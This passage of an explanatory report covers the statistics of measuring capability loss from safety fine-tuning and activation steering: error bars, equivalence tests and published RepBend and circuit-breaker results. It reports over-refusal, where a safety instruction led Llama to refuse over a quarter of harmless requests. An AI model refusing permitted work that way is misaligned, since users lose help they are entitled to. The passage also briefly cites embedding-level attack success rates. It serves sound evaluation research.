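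Always choosing the most probable token makes reruns nearly identical, but it doesn't remove the underlying uncertainty. If a model has a 60% chance of answering a true-or-false question correctly when it samples, it will answer correctly every time without sampling. If the chance is 40%, it will fail every time. Miller warns against lowering the sampling temperature to reduce noise, because this can turn prediction noise into larger differences between questions, which repeated runs can't average out.

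Whether data noise matters depends on the claim. NIST's *New Report*, a 2026 announcement from the US standards agency, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which covers only the questions in the test, from generalized accuracy, which covers all similar questions. If both models give fixed answers, the 2-point loss on these 1,319 problems is exact. But a study of capability loss is about arithmetic in general, so it needs the wider interval that allows for the choice of questions.

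#### Related questions

The formulas so far assume that questions are independent. AGIEval's reading tasks break this assumption because several questions share a passage, and a model that misreads the passage may get all of them wrong. Miller handles this with clustered standard errors, which treat each group of related questions as the unit of sampling. On DROP, a reading test with about 16 questions per passage, the clustered standard error of a model's score was 3.05 times the ordinary standard error. On RACE-H, a reading test with three or four questions per passage, it was only 1.10 times as large.

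The correction for an accuracy gap may be smaller, because it depends on whether the *changes* in the marks are correlated. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, asked fine-tuned models six paraphrases of each question and measured how much the correlation among the answers increased the uncertainty. The factor was 0.9 (no increase) where behaviour had barely changed, and 3.0 where it had changed most. If the AGIEval interval in the example needed to be 1.5 times as wide, the gap would be +0.5 ± 0.9. Collecting more answers to the same questions would not narrow the interval, and treating those answers as new questions would understate the error.

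#### Training seeds

Fine-tuning the same model again with a different random seed changes the order of the training data and some starting weights, and so produces a slightly different model. The effect on scores varies widely:

- *Is Human-Readable Text Necessary for Effective LLM Fine-Tuning?* (2026) reports standard deviations over three runs of about 0.15 points on MMLU for an 8-billion-parameter model and 0.2 points on GSM8K for a 14-billion-parameter one.
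- *Fine-tuning Multi-modal LLMs with ART* (2026) found between 0.9 and 1.8 points on GSM8K, depending on the training method, for a model with only 0.8 billion parameters.
- In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), the variation between training runs was about twice the sampling error of ±3.4 points on a 1,000-question test.

Three runs are too few to estimate a standard deviation precisely. If the scores follow a bell curve, the true value could be anywhere from about half the observed value to about six times it. The observed spread also includes some of the chance changes in answers that the paired error already covers, so adding the two would count those changes twice.

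If the true GSM8K accuracy of the changed model varies between training runs with a standard deviation of 1 point, the combined standard error is √(0.78² + 1²), or 1.27, and the gap becomes −2.0 ± 2.5 points. The loss is still significant for the particular model the researchers trained, but they could no longer confidently claim that the training method causes a loss. Only more training runs can reduce the error from this variation.

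#### Choosing the best of many settings

Separation methods such as RepBend have many adjustable settings. If researchers choose the settings with the best benchmark score and then report that score, it will be too high, because those settings probably scored best partly by chance.

Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, gives the expected exaggeration when K equally good options have independent errors:

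exaggeration = E[ max(Z₁, …, Z_K) ] × σ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and the first factor is the expected maximum of K draws from a standard normal distribution, about 1.54 for ten draws. If ten settings all lower GSM8K scores by 2 points and each measured gap has an independent error of 0.78 points, the best-looking setting will show a loss of only about 0.8 points. In practice, settings tested on the same questions share some of their error, so the exaggeration would be smaller.

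Re-evaluating the top-scoring model removes the luck in its sampled answers, and retraining it with a new seed removes the luck of the original seed. Any advantage from the particular questions remains until researchers test the model on questions they didn't use to select it.

| Source of noise | More answers to the same questions | More training runs | More questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of questions | no help | no help | reduces it |
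| Sampled answers | reduces it | reduces it | reduces it |
| Related questions | no help | no help | reduces it if they come from new groups |
| Training seed | no help | reduces it | no help |
| Choosing the best setting | removes part | removes part | removes the rest if the questions are fresh |

### Published errors that are too small

In an October 2026 paper on drift, Kaplan cites Miller, Wang and Messing in arguing that language-model tests need better error analysis. Kaplan repeats Messing's estimate that reported standard errors are typically 40% to 60% too small. The current version of Messing's paper gives 53% to 70%, so the corrected errors are about two to three times as large as the reported ones. These figures come from tests of safety and political ideology in which other language models judged the answers. In the safety test, much of the missing error came from disagreement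 among the judges.

The correction should be much smaller for benchmarks with answer keys. When Messing analysed MMLU, differences between questions accounted for about 80% of the variance and the wording of the prompt for only 2.7%. An ordinary standard error already covers the differences between questions, so the results from judged tests don't justify doubling the intervals for GSM8K, MMLU and AGIEval.

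Error bars based only on reruns are a more serious problem for these benchmarks. Wang criticises the use of such intervals in Terminal-Bench, a test of computer tasks, because they leave out the uncertainty from the choice of questions. In Messing's reanalysis, the published intervals did not overlap for 4 of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models on the Terminal-Bench leaderboard. When the intervals also accounted for the choice of tasks and the software running the models, they overlapped for all 16 pairs.

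Published error estimates can also be too large. Wang points out that Meta's Llama 3 report gave unpaired confidence intervals, which are wider than necessary for comparing models on the same questions. In a study of separation training, the same mistake can make a real loss look like noise, as it did with the 2-point GSM8K loss in the example.

Kaplan checks the size of the errors by comparing two independent sets of answers from the same model. The true difference is zero, so any measured gap is noise. The same check on GSM8K would show how much of the discordance comes from sampling answers and how much from changing the model, but it wouldn't measure variation between training runs.

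## What losses have experiments found?

The measured effects of separation training range from no detectable change to a 26-point loss on GSM8K, and two research groups disagree about the method behind the largest loss. Activation steering usually reduces capability only a little when it is weak and much more when it is strong. Direct evidence on separation training is limited because most of the usable before-and-after scores come from two papers, both on models with at most 14 billion parameters. Neither paper tested AGIEval.

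### Separation training on GSM8K and MMLU

In the ES2 paper's abstract, Zhao and colleagues describe general capabilities as comparable after training, and the abstract of *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Representation-Space Separability* reports strong general performance for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. Neither abstract gives benchmark scores, so readers can't tell from them whether any loss was closer to 0.2 points or 2. The two abstracts on moral concepts by Li, Teng and colleagues don't mention general benchmarks.

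Yousefpour and colleagues do publish scores for RepBend, which pushes the hidden states of harmful text away from their original positions:

| Model | Benchmark | Questions | Before | After | Gap, with approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | GSM8K | probably 200 | 44.5 | 41.0 | −3.5 ± 6.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | GSM8K | probably 200 | 74.5 | 73.0 | −1.5 ± 6.0 |
| Mistral 7B | MMLU | 14,042 assumed | 60.2 | 59.5 | −0.7 ± 0.8 |
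| Llama 3 8B | MMLU | 14,042 assumed | 65.9 | 64.9 | −1.0 ± 0.8 |
| Gemma 2 2B | MMLU | 14,042 assumed | 58.0 | 58.1 | +0.2 ± 0.8 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | MMLU | 14,042 assumed | 79.6 | 78.9 | −0.7 ± 0.7 |

The intervals use Wang's estimate of how much typical pairs of models disagree, so they are probably somewhat too wide for a model and its fine-tuned copy.

The GSM8K test appears to have used 200 questions, because all 15 GSM8K scores in the paper's main capability table are multiples of half a point. The full test of 1,319 questions could not produce a score of exactly 74.5%. On 200 questions, Llama's loss amounts to three problems and Mistral's to seven. A true loss would have to be roughly 6 to 9 points to have an 80% chance of reaching significance, so these two results can't rule out a loss of several points.

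The MMLU results are more informative. If the researchers ran the full test, the losses for Llama and Qwen are slightly larger than chance would usually produce. However, another table in the same paper lists Llama's score after training as 65.1, which would reduce its loss to 0.8 points and make it barely significant.

Simko and colleagues compared several methods on Llama 3 8B. For circuit breakers and RepBend, they downloaded the models that the methods' inventors had released:

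| Method | GSM8K | Gap | MMLU | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 75.4 | | 63.7 | |
| Circuit breakers | 75.4 | +0.1 ± 2.3 | 63.6 | −0.2 ± 0.8 |
| RepBend | 49.1 | −26.3 ± 3 | 60.3 | −3.5 ± 0.8 |
| Triplet loss | 74.3 | −1.1 ± 2.3 | 63.9 | +0.1 ± 0.8 |
| Triplet loss with attack module | 74.9 | −0.5 ± 2.3 | 63.4 | −0.3 ± 0.8 |

These GSM8K percentages are consistent with using the full test of 1,319 questions. The original model would have answered 994 correctly, the triplet model 980 and the RepBend model 647. The triplet model's result is compatible with a change between a loss of 3.4 points and a gain of 1.3, so it is good evidence against a large loss but doesn't rule out a loss of 2 points.

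RepBend lost the most arithmetic ability and also gave the least protection when Simko and colleagues attacked the models by optimising the numbers fed into them instead of the words. On 41 harmful requests, judged by the stricter of two automated graders, these attacks succeeded 39% of the time against the public RepBend model, 29% against circuit breakers and 12% against the triplet model. They succeeded only 5% of the time against the triplet model trained with the attack module, which lost almost no arithmetic ability. Safety and capability may trade off within each method as its settings change, but this does not explain the differences between methods.

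An earlier method, *Representation Noising* (2024), pushes the hidden states of harmful text toward random noise, so that later fine-tuning can't easily restore harmful behaviour. It lowered Llama 2 7B's MMLU score from 46% to 45%. The published scores are whole percentages, so the unrounded loss could be anywhere from almost nothing to almost 2 points. The figures therefore don't fully support the paper's claim that the method "does not degrade capability". Scores on three of the four other capability tests in the same table also fell, by 1 or 2 points, and the fourth did not change.

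### The conflict over RepBend

Yousefpour and colleagues measured 73.0% on GSM8K for their Llama model after RepBend, and Simko and colleagues measured 49.1%. The gap is too large to be due to chance, since the two scores are about seven standard errors apart even with only 200 questions in the first test.

The two groups' scores for the original Llama model are almost the same, 74.5% and 75.4%, so neither group simply ran a harder test. Whatever differs between their set-ups affects only the changed model.

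The same pattern appears on TruthfulQA, a benchmark whose questions invite common misconceptions. Simko and colleagues found that the score for written answers fell from 46.4% to 2.1% with RepBend. Yousefpour and colleagues found a slight rise, from 60.8% to 62.7%. They apparently also tested written answers, since they list two judge models for grading them.

The multiple-choice results from Simko and colleagues look quite different:

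| Test | Form of answer | Original | RepBend | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | choice | 81.6 | 81.0 | −0.6 |
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | choice | 57.8 | 60.6 | +2.8 |
| MMLU | choice | 63.7 | 60.3 | −3.5 |
| TruthfulQA, first scoring rule | choice | 36.2 | 41.0 | +4.8 |
| TruthfulQA, second scoring rule | choice | 51.7 | 60.1 | +8.4 |
| GSM8K | written | 75.4 | 49.1 | −26.3 |
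| TruthfulQA | written | 46.4 | 2.1 | −44.3 |

The model had largely lost the ability to write acceptable answers to some kinds of question, but the mean of its five multiple-choice scores rose from 58.2 to 60.6. A paper that reported only those five scores could have presented the model as an improvement on the original.

Simko and colleagues suggest that RepBend overfitted to its defensive goal. This may be right for the public model, but a result from Yousefpour and colleagues is hard to reconcile with a general collapse. Their Llama model produced garbled text for only three of 320 plainly harmful requests. Garbling should be most common on harmful requests, since training moved those hidden states the furthest, yet the public model solved a net 347 fewer arithmetic problems. Refusals are shorter than worked solutions, so they have fewer chances to go wrong, but that seems unlikely to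 explain the whole difference.

Two explanations remain plausible. The public weights may come from a different training run from the one in the paper. Or the two groups may have formatted their prompts differently, for instance with and without the chat template, and RepBend may have harmed the model's performance under only one format. Running both groups' evaluation software on the same public weights, with and without the template, would probably show which explanation is right.

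Even if formatting turns out to be the cause, the loss would still be real. The original model scored about 75% under both set-ups, so a model that can do arithmetic in only one of them has become less robust. This matters because many people who download a model will use it in ways its developers did not test.

### Losses on other tests

After RepBend was applied, the mean score over eight benchmarks fell by 1.5 points for Mistral 7B and 1.2 for Llama 3 8B. Yousefpour and colleagues call the effect on general capability negligible. Few of the individual falls would be convincing alone, but 14 of the 16 scores fell. If each score had been equally likely to rise or fall, the chance of 14 or more falls would be about 0.2%.

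All eight scores for a model come from the same trained weights, so the 16 results aren't fully independent and the real odds are less extreme. A small true loss still seems much more likely than none. When the researchers trained circuit breakers themselves, 10 of the 16 scores fell, and chance alone would produce at least that many drops more than a fifth of the time.

The size of the loss also depends heavily on the test. The same paper includes two rival methods that did much more damage to Llama 3 8B, in very different places:

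| Method | MMLU | GSM8K | Hard reasoning (BBH) | Programming | MT-Bench, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 65.9 | 74.5 | 62.3 | 56.3 | 7.84 |
| RepBend | 64.9 | 73.0 | 58.8 | 52.4 | 7.71 |
| Circuit breakers | 65.7 | 76.0 | 60.5 | 51.7 | 7.74 |
| RMU | 58.2 | 73.5 | 45.6 | 46.0 | 4.01 |
| Task arithmetic | 66.1 | 3.0 | 66.3 | 47.7 | 7.00 |

RMU trains a model to move its hidden states for harmful text toward a random target, so it is in the same broad family as RepBend and circuit breakers. It nearly halved the model's grade for open-ended answers and lowered its MMLU score by 7.7 points, but its GSM8K score fell by only one point. On Mistral, RMU lowered both MMLU and GSM8K scores by about 10 points. Researchers often tune a rival method less carefully than their own, so these figures may exaggerate the drops RMU typically causes. They still show that training on hidden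 states can lower scores substantially even when the loss function includes a term for retaining harmless behaviour, as RMU's does.

Task arithmetic takes the weight changes learned from safe text and subtracts a fraction of those learned from harmful text, without training on hidden states. The resulting model could answer almost no GSM8K problems, but its MMLU score held steady and its BBH score rose by 4 points. Tests on MMLU and BBH alone would have missed the loss. BBH also requires several steps of reasoning, so the model could probably still reason. A change in how it wrote out its answers might explain much of the drop on GSM8K.

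The largest apparent loss on programming is probably a misprint. The paper lists 19.6% for the public circuit-breaker version of Mistral, 37.2% for the original, and 35.7% for another model, R2D2. These scores match the paper's separate table of averages, to within rounding, only if the circuit-breaker and R2D2 scores are swapped. With that correction, circuit breakers lower Mistral's programming score by only about 1.5 points.

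The clearest loss Yousefpour and colleagues found with RepBend was in compliance with harmless requests written to resemble attacks. Gemma 2 2B complied with 98.8% of these requests before training and 82.8% afterwards, while its MMLU score rose slightly. Mistral's compliance fell from 100% to 93.6% and Llama's from 92.0% to 89.2%, while Qwen2.5 14B's hardly changed. For Gemma and Qwen, the researchers reused layers and loss weights chosen for other models and tuned only the learning rate and number of steps. Gemma's loss may therefore be closer to what a new user would get than the results for Mistral and Llama, which were carefully tuned.

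### How steering losses grow with strength

Steering experiments can test many strengths without retraining the model, so they show more fully how loss grows with steering strength. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (*Does Steering Break Your Model?*, 2026) introduced a test suite called SteerScope and ran 23 steering methods on the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2. They tried to make the models work each of 500 concepts into their answers, then measured how far eleven other scores fell, including those for MMLU, competition mathematics, fluency, social bias and refusals.

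The researchers divided each drop by the full possible range of its score and averaged the eleven results. For most methods with an adjustable strength, this average damage grew as the concept became more prominent in the answers. The best-performing method, A-PSR, learns a direction for each layer and adjusts the strength for each token. On the 9-billion-parameter model, it raised expression of the concept by 1.3 points on a two-point scale, and the eleven side-effect scores worsened by an average of 12% of their range.

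That 12% can't be converted into a loss on MMLU, because the same average could come from moderate damage everywhere or from severe damage to fluency and none to knowledge. The mathematics test also used only the easiest of the benchmark's five levels, so it would tend to miss damage that builds up over long solutions. The MMLU test was large, with 10,000 answers per setting (20 questions for each of 500 concepts), but its average can hide a severe loss on a few concepts.

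Very weak steering sometimes improved MMLU accuracy. When Yang and colleagues reversed the steering direction on the smaller model, the gains disappeared or turned into losses. This suggests that the gains came from how the particular concept related to the test, not from a general benefit of small disturbances.

A simple invented formula can reproduce this pattern. Suppose that a push of strength s changes accuracy by s − s²/2 percentage points. The first term depends on the direction of the push, and the second is a cost that grows with its size in either direction:

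| Strength | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in accuracy | −4.0 | −1.5 | 0 | +0.5 | 0 | −1.5 | −4.0 |

At a strength of 2, the intervention is already doing harm, but the accuracy gap is exactly zero because a gain happens to offset the loss. The harm would show at a slightly higher strength. A test at a single strength could miss such harm by chance, and so could a test of separation training stopped after a fixed number of steps.

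Strong interventions cause clearer losses. In *Mind the Performance Gap*, which Yang and colleagues cite, Sprejer and colleagues (2026) found that steering internal features lowered MMLU accuracy from 66% to 46% in one model and from 87% to 73% in another. The second model had the larger proportional increase in errors. Its error rate roughly doubled, from 13% to 27%, while the first model's rose by about three fifths, from 34% to 54%.

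A paper's summary of its results can understate these losses. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) tested several models at various steering strengths on MMLU and on TriviaQA, a test of factual recall. It describes performance as "virtually unchanged", with the largest change typically below 5%. Ten of the twelve columns of results fit that description, but the largest changes in the other two were 8.5 and 12.3 points.

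These are absolute changes, so they could be gains, and the largest of many noisy results will always look somewhat extreme, but 12.3 points is still a large change. It is also surprising that five other columns show a maximum change of exactly 0.0, because Kübler and colleagues saw some marks change even when they reran an unchanged model. Steering that left accuracy identical at every strength may have been too weak to test whether it harms capabilities.

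### Prompting moves scores too

A written instruction changes no weights, and removing it restores the original behaviour. Yet it can lower benchmark scores by as much as separation training does. Yousefpour and colleagues put one of five short safety instructions before each request, such as an instruction not to answer harmful prompts:

| Model | Method | MMLU gap | MT-Bench gap | Harmless requests answered, change in points |
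|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | Safety instruction | −0.9 | −0.22 | −1.2 |
| Mistral 7B | RepBend | −0.7 | −0.22 | −6.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | Safety instruction | −1.5 | −0.66 | −26.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | RepBend | −0.8 to −1.0 | −0.13 | −2.8 |

The last column again uses harmless requests written to resemble attacks. The safety instruction made Llama refuse more than a quarter of the requests it would otherwise have answered. On general knowledge too, the one-sentence instruction lowered Llama's score at least as much as RepBend did.

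A one-point fall on MMLU is therefore weak evidence that training has destroyed any knowledge. The model may only have become more cautious or changed how it approaches questions. The fall could still matter, because the effects of fine-tuning stay with the model, whereas a developer can leave out the safety instruction when it isn't needed.

In SteerScope, too, no activation steering method on either Gemma model expressed the target concept more strongly than the best prompting method without causing more average damage. That average counts all eleven side effects equally, so Yang and colleagues also tried a million random sets of weights. Prompting remained unbeaten in more than 99.8% of them. When they favoured sets that gave heavy weight to only a few side effects, the figure fell to 89% for the smaller model and 92% for the larger. Someone who cares about only one ability, such as mathematics,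 might therefore find a steering method that does better.

The scores for ordinary English instructions on Gemma 2 9B give a sense of the differences. A language model judged each answer from 0 to 2 on each quality:

| Method | Concept expression gained | Relevance lost | Fluency lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written for each concept | 1.08 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| One fixed prompt | 1.45 | 0.51 | −0.03 |
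| A-PSR (every layer) | 1.41 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| S-PSR (one layer) | 1.22 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 0.82 | 0.19 | 0.11 |
| Difference in means | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.14 |

The fixed prompt lost the most relevance here, partly because it told the model to bring in the concept even when it had nothing to do with the question. Instructions also explain part of the loss for the methods that learned from example answers, since those examples were allowed to be less than fully coherent. Fluency is a better sign of unintended damage, and both prompts did better on it than every steering method in the table.

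Simple difference-in-means steering performed worst overall, with less than half the effect of the tailored prompt and far more damage. Methods that learn their interventions from examples generally did better than methods that compute a direction from statistics alone. This is mildly encouraging for separation training, which also learns from examples and can include a penalty for unwanted changes.

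### What makes the loss larger

The loss depends heavily on how many tokens an intervention changes, as well as on its strength. In Bhandari and Wade's experiments, MMLU accuracy collapsed only when they steered every token rather than just the last one. Because separation training changes the weights, it can affect every token, so experiments that steer all tokens are the closer comparison.

Intervening only when a condition holds should reduce the loss, provided ordinary text doesn't meet the condition. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* tested this on Llama 3.3 70B with a method called StTP, which moves a token's hidden state only if it lies on the wrong side of a boundary. Steering toward compassion largely preserved the model's capabilities. Steering toward honesty lowered MMLU accuracy by 16 points at the chosen strength, and results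 on two tests of open-ended answers also got worse.

The paper traces the damage to the position of the boundary. In this model, neutral text happened to lie on the dishonest side, so a method meant to intervene only when needed also acted on a great deal of harmless text, including ordinary questions. Separation training carries a similar risk for harmless requests that sound dangerous.

The choice of direction can matter as much as the choice of concept. *FaithSteer-BENCH* (2026) used several methods to steer four models on the same behaviour, willingness to coordinate with other AI systems. CAA adds a difference in means. PCA and TopPC use the direction along which hidden states vary most, and ITI, short for inference-time intervention, shifts selected parts of the model's attention layers. MMLU accuracy, in percent, was as follows:

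| Method | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Qwen2.5 7B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 66 | 59 | 68 | 71 |
| CAA | 66 | 60 | 68 | 71 |
| PCA | 49 | 60 | 67 | 67 |
| TopPC | 49 | 61 | 67 | 67 |
| ITI | 59 | 61 | 67 | 70 |

PCA lowered Llama 2 7B's score by 17 points, while CAA did not lower it. The direction in which hidden states vary most may carry a lot of information unrelated to the target behaviour, so disturbing it could do more harm. The methods may also have moved the hidden states by different amounts.

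The starting score of 66% for Llama 2 7B is unusually high, however. *Representation Noising* gives 46% for the chat version of the same model, and a 7-billion-parameter model would not normally outscore the 13-billion-parameter version. The score may come from a subset of MMLU or an unusual scoring method. Comparing scores within one column can still be informative, but the 17-point loss may not carry over to the full test.

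The evidence on how many layers to steer is less clear. In SteerScope, A-PSR acts on every layer, while S-PSR acts only on layer 20. A-PSR had a stronger effect and did less damage on both Gemma models, perhaps because many small pushes keep hidden states closer to their usual range than one large push does. On the smaller model, S-PSR reduced fluency by 0.38 points on the two-point scale, compared with 0.07 for A-PSR.

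Yousefpour and colleagues warn that RepBend, a separation training method, needs more tuning to keep general capability high because it focuses on later layers. They compared layers on attacks and refusals, not on GSM8K or MMLU, so the size of that extra risk is unknown.

Larger models don't consistently lose less. In the FaithSteer-BENCH results, the 7-billion-parameter Llama lost 17 points while the 13-billion-parameter one lost none. But the 16-point loss under honesty steering happened in a 70-billion-parameter model. In SteerScope, A-PSR did almost the same average damage to both Gemma models. Those two models are also hard to compare for methods that act on one layer, because layer 20 is about three quarters of the way through the smaller model but only about halfway through the larger one.

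Size may matter more for how cleanly a model separates harmful behaviour from everything else. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) tested this by deleting selected weights, a method called pruning. Pruning could not remove harmful generation from a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model without also removing its general usefulness. It could in the 7-billion-parameter version, though with a significant loss of usefulness, and it worked most cleanly in the 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions.

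However, the same paper found that pruning the weights Llama uses to recognise harmful text also damaged its basic language ability. Those weights were less separate from the rest of the model than the weights involved in producing harmful text or refusing to, which were fairly separate. Separation training changes how a model represents harmful text, which is closer to recognition than to generation. Pruning is much less precise than fine-tuning with a KL penalty, so this result is a reason to test for damage but doesn't predict how large it will be.

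Losses also tend to be larger in languages other than the one used for training. Yang and colleagues trained their interventions in English, then tested them in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. Of the 13 methods that had a clear effect in English on the smaller Gemma model, 11 reduced the relevance of answers more in the other languages, and 9 reduced fluency more. Difference-in-means steering reduced fluency by 0.26 points in English and 0.58 in the other languages, while the tailored prompt reduced it by less than 0.02 in both cases. GSM8K and MMLU are both in English, so they would not detect these losses. More than half of AGIEval's questions are in Chinese, so its absence from the published results for RepBend and the triplet method is an important gap.

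## When does "no measurable loss" show that capability was preserved?

A paper may report no significant loss of capability because the method did little damage, or because the test was too small to detect the damage. To show that the damage is small, researchers need to decide how large a loss would matter and then collect enough data to rule out a loss of that size. Even then, their conclusion covers only the abilities and conditions they tested.

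### Why a non-significant result is weak evidence

A significance test assumes that two models are equally accurate and checks whether the data contradict that assumption. If they don't, the models may be equal, or they may differ by any amount inside the confidence interval. *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, a primer for scientists, calls such a result an absence of evidence for a difference, which researchers often misread as evidence of no difference. For example, the non-significant GSM8K loss that Yousefpour and colleagues measured for Llama after RepBend was consistent with a true loss of about 7 points.

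Treating "no significant loss" as proof that capability was preserved also rewards researchers for running small tests, which are more likely to miss a real loss. If separation training lowered a model's true GSM8K accuracy by 5 points and changed whether its answer was correct on 8% of questions (the discordance rate), a researcher who ran only 100 questions would miss the loss more than half the time and could then report "no significant loss".

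### Testing whether a loss is small enough

An equivalence test reverses the usual burden of proof by assuming that the true difference is at least as large as the equivalence margin. Researchers can claim equivalence only if the data contradict this assumption. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) explains the usual procedure, two one-sided tests (TOST). One test is used to rule out a loss as large as the margin, and the other to rule out a gain that large. If each test allows a 5% risk of error, both succeed exactly when the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies inside the margin on both sides.

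A gain in capability is no reason to reject a safety method, so a non-inferiority test, which looks only for a loss, usually fits the question better. The changed model passes if

accuracy gap − 1.645 × SE > −m

where SE is the standard error of the paired difference and m is the margin. The invented three-benchmark results give:

| | Accuracy gap | 90% interval | Passes a 1-point margin? | Passes a 0.5-point margin? |
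|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | −2.0 | −3.3 to −0.7 | no | no |
| MMLU | +0.3 | 0.0 to +0.6 | yes | yes |
| AGIEval | +0.5 | 0.0 to +1.0 | yes | yes |
| Mean of the three | −0.4 | −0.9 to +0.1 | yes | no |

The mean passes the 1-point margin even though GSM8K accuracy has fallen significantly, possibly by more than 3 points. Pooling all the questions is more lenient, because the pooled gap of +0.2 passes even the half-point margin. A method therefore has to pass on each benchmark to support the claim that it preserved all three abilities.

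That requirement needs no correction for multiple testing, since the claim fails if any one test fails. But an undamaged model with an 80% chance of passing each of three independent tests will pass all three only 51% of the time. GSM8K is the hardest to pass because it has the fewest questions. With a discordance rate of 8% and a 1-point margin, a model with no true loss would pass on the full GSM8K question set only about 36% of the time, so a failed test doesn't show that a model is worse.

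Tests for a difference and tests for equivalence can give any combination of answers. *MoE-Sieve* (2026) compared a cheaper form of LoRA fine-tuning with the full form over eight training seeds:

| Model and test | Difference in points | Significant difference? | Equivalent within 1 point? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE, GSM8K | −0.08 | no | yes |
| Qwen, HellaSwag | +0.73 | yes | yes |
| OLMoE, Spider (database queries) | +0.30 | no | not shown |

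The HellaSwag difference is probably real but smaller than a point. The Spider difference looks smaller, but the results varied so much between seeds that the data establish equivalence only within a 3-point margin.

Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, worked out how many questions an equivalence claim needs:

n = (1.645 + 0.84)² × d / m²

The discordance rate, d, comes from 1,707 published comparisons between compressed models and their originals. For a 2-point margin and a typical discordance rate, the formula gives a required sample of 2,164 questions for MMLU, 1,184 for GSM8K and 749 for GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. GPQA requires fewer questions than MMLU, although it is harder, because compression changed the marks on only 4.8% of its questions, compared with 14% for MMLU.

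With these sample sizes, an undamaged model has an 80% chance of passing a non-inferiority test, but only a 60% chance of passing the two-sided test that Singh describes. Raising the latter to 80% means allowing only a 10% chance of failure at each end, which replaces 0.84 in the formula with 1.28. GSM8K would then need about 1,640 questions, more than it contains.

Both versions assume that the true loss is zero. If the true loss is 1 point and the margin is 2, the gap between them is 1 point instead of 2, so the test needs about four times as many questions.

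### Choosing a margin

Lakens recommends setting the margin at the smallest effect that would matter. Medicine sometimes has a natural reference point. *Making 'null effects' informative* gives the example of back pain, which patients rate on a 100-millimetre line. Patients report feeling "slightly better" instead of "equal" when their rating changes by 9 millimetres.

GSM8K has no obvious equivalent, but a margin can still have a practical basis, such as the number of extra errors it allows. A fall in accuracy from 86% to 84% raises the number of wrong answers by a seventh, while a fall from 98% to 96% doubles it, so a 2-point margin allows a much larger relative increase in errors for a strong model.

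Another way to set the margin is to look at changes that developers already accept. When Kübler and colleagues ran an unchanged Llama model on different hardware, its accuracy on one benchmark moved by about half a point. A much tighter margin on a test of that size would be hard to justify. In tests by Yousefpour and colleagues, a short safety instruction lowered Llama's MMLU score by 1.5 points. A developer who would otherwise use that instruction might accept a similar loss from training, although training is harder to undo.

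Earlier studies can also supply a margin. *Effects of tDCS on the attentional blink revisited*, a replication of an experiment with weak electrical brain stimulation, set its margin at the effect size that the original study had a 33% chance of detecting. With a discordance rate of 8%, this rule gives a margin of about 1.2 points if the earlier study ran the full GSM8K test and 4.3 points if it ran 100 questions. The rule helps in judging whether an earlier study could have found what it reported, but it is a poor guide to how much capability loss is acceptable, because the least sensitive study would give the widest margin.

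The main objection to this approach is that any margin is partly arbitrary. Campbell and Gustafson (2018), in *What to make of equivalence testing with a post-specified margin?*, note that a very small margin leaves a test with little power, while a very large one makes a claim of equivalence meaningless. *NOLLI* (2026), a benchmark of puzzles in English and Korean, used a large margin of 10 points. It found twelve models equivalent across the two languages, although four of them showed significant differences of up to 4.8 points. The margin matched the width of the benchmark's difficulty bands, but it would be far too wide to show that training had preserved a model's arithmetic.

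*Equivalence testing with data-dependent and post-hoc equivalence margins* (2026) takes the objection further by questioning whether researchers should treat equivalence as a yes-or-no test at all. A test's error guarantee applies only to the chosen margin, so the guarantee has little value if nobody can defend that margin.

This is a good reason to publish the interval as well as the verdict, but not to leave out the margin. An author who calls a loss "negligible" is already using an unstated margin. Singh audited 16 published claims that a compressed model matched its original. None stated a margin in advance, and ten gave no number, only words such as "negligible" or "matches".

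Singh's audit also shows how much a verdict can depend on the margin. An early version used each source's largest reported loss as that source's margin, and four evaluations appeared too small to support their claims. This was circular, because the measured loss was also the standard for judging it. Under the 2-point margin that Singh had registered in advance, only one of the 11 claims with enough information to assess rested on too small an evaluation.

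Researchers who didn't fix a margin beforehand can still report the smallest margin their data would pass. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026), a paper on models that grade other models, calls these figures exclusion bounds and does not treat them as proof of equivalence. When a bound is too wide to be useful, the paper calls the result inconclusive. *PRISM* (2026), a study of steering in models that use tools, discloses that a reviewer suggested its 7-point margin after the main results were in, and labels the analysis exploratory.

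In the three-benchmark example, the smallest passing margin for GSM8K is about 3.3 points. In the published results, it is about 3 points for the triplet method and about 6.5 points for RepBend on Llama in the test by Yousefpour and colleagues.

A claim of equivalence is also more convincing when some system fails at the same margin. *Generating Workflow DAGs from Natural Language with Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2026) fixed a 5-point margin for comparing systems on 635 rules. One system passed against GPT-5.2, while the best version based on GPT-4.1 would have needed a margin of 12 points to pass. This contrast suggests that the 5-point margin wasn't too generous. The paper presents it as evidence that the pass was not due to low power, but low power makes an equivalence test harder to pass.

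Small losses can also add up. If a developer modifies a model five times and each version scores 0.8 points lower than the last, every step may pass a 1-point margin while the total loss reaches 4 points. Comparing each new version with the original model measures the total loss.

### Checking the measuring instrument

A narrow interval around zero is weak evidence that capability was preserved if the test can't detect the damage. Researchers therefore need evidence that their test gives zero when nothing has changed and shows a loss when they know there is one.

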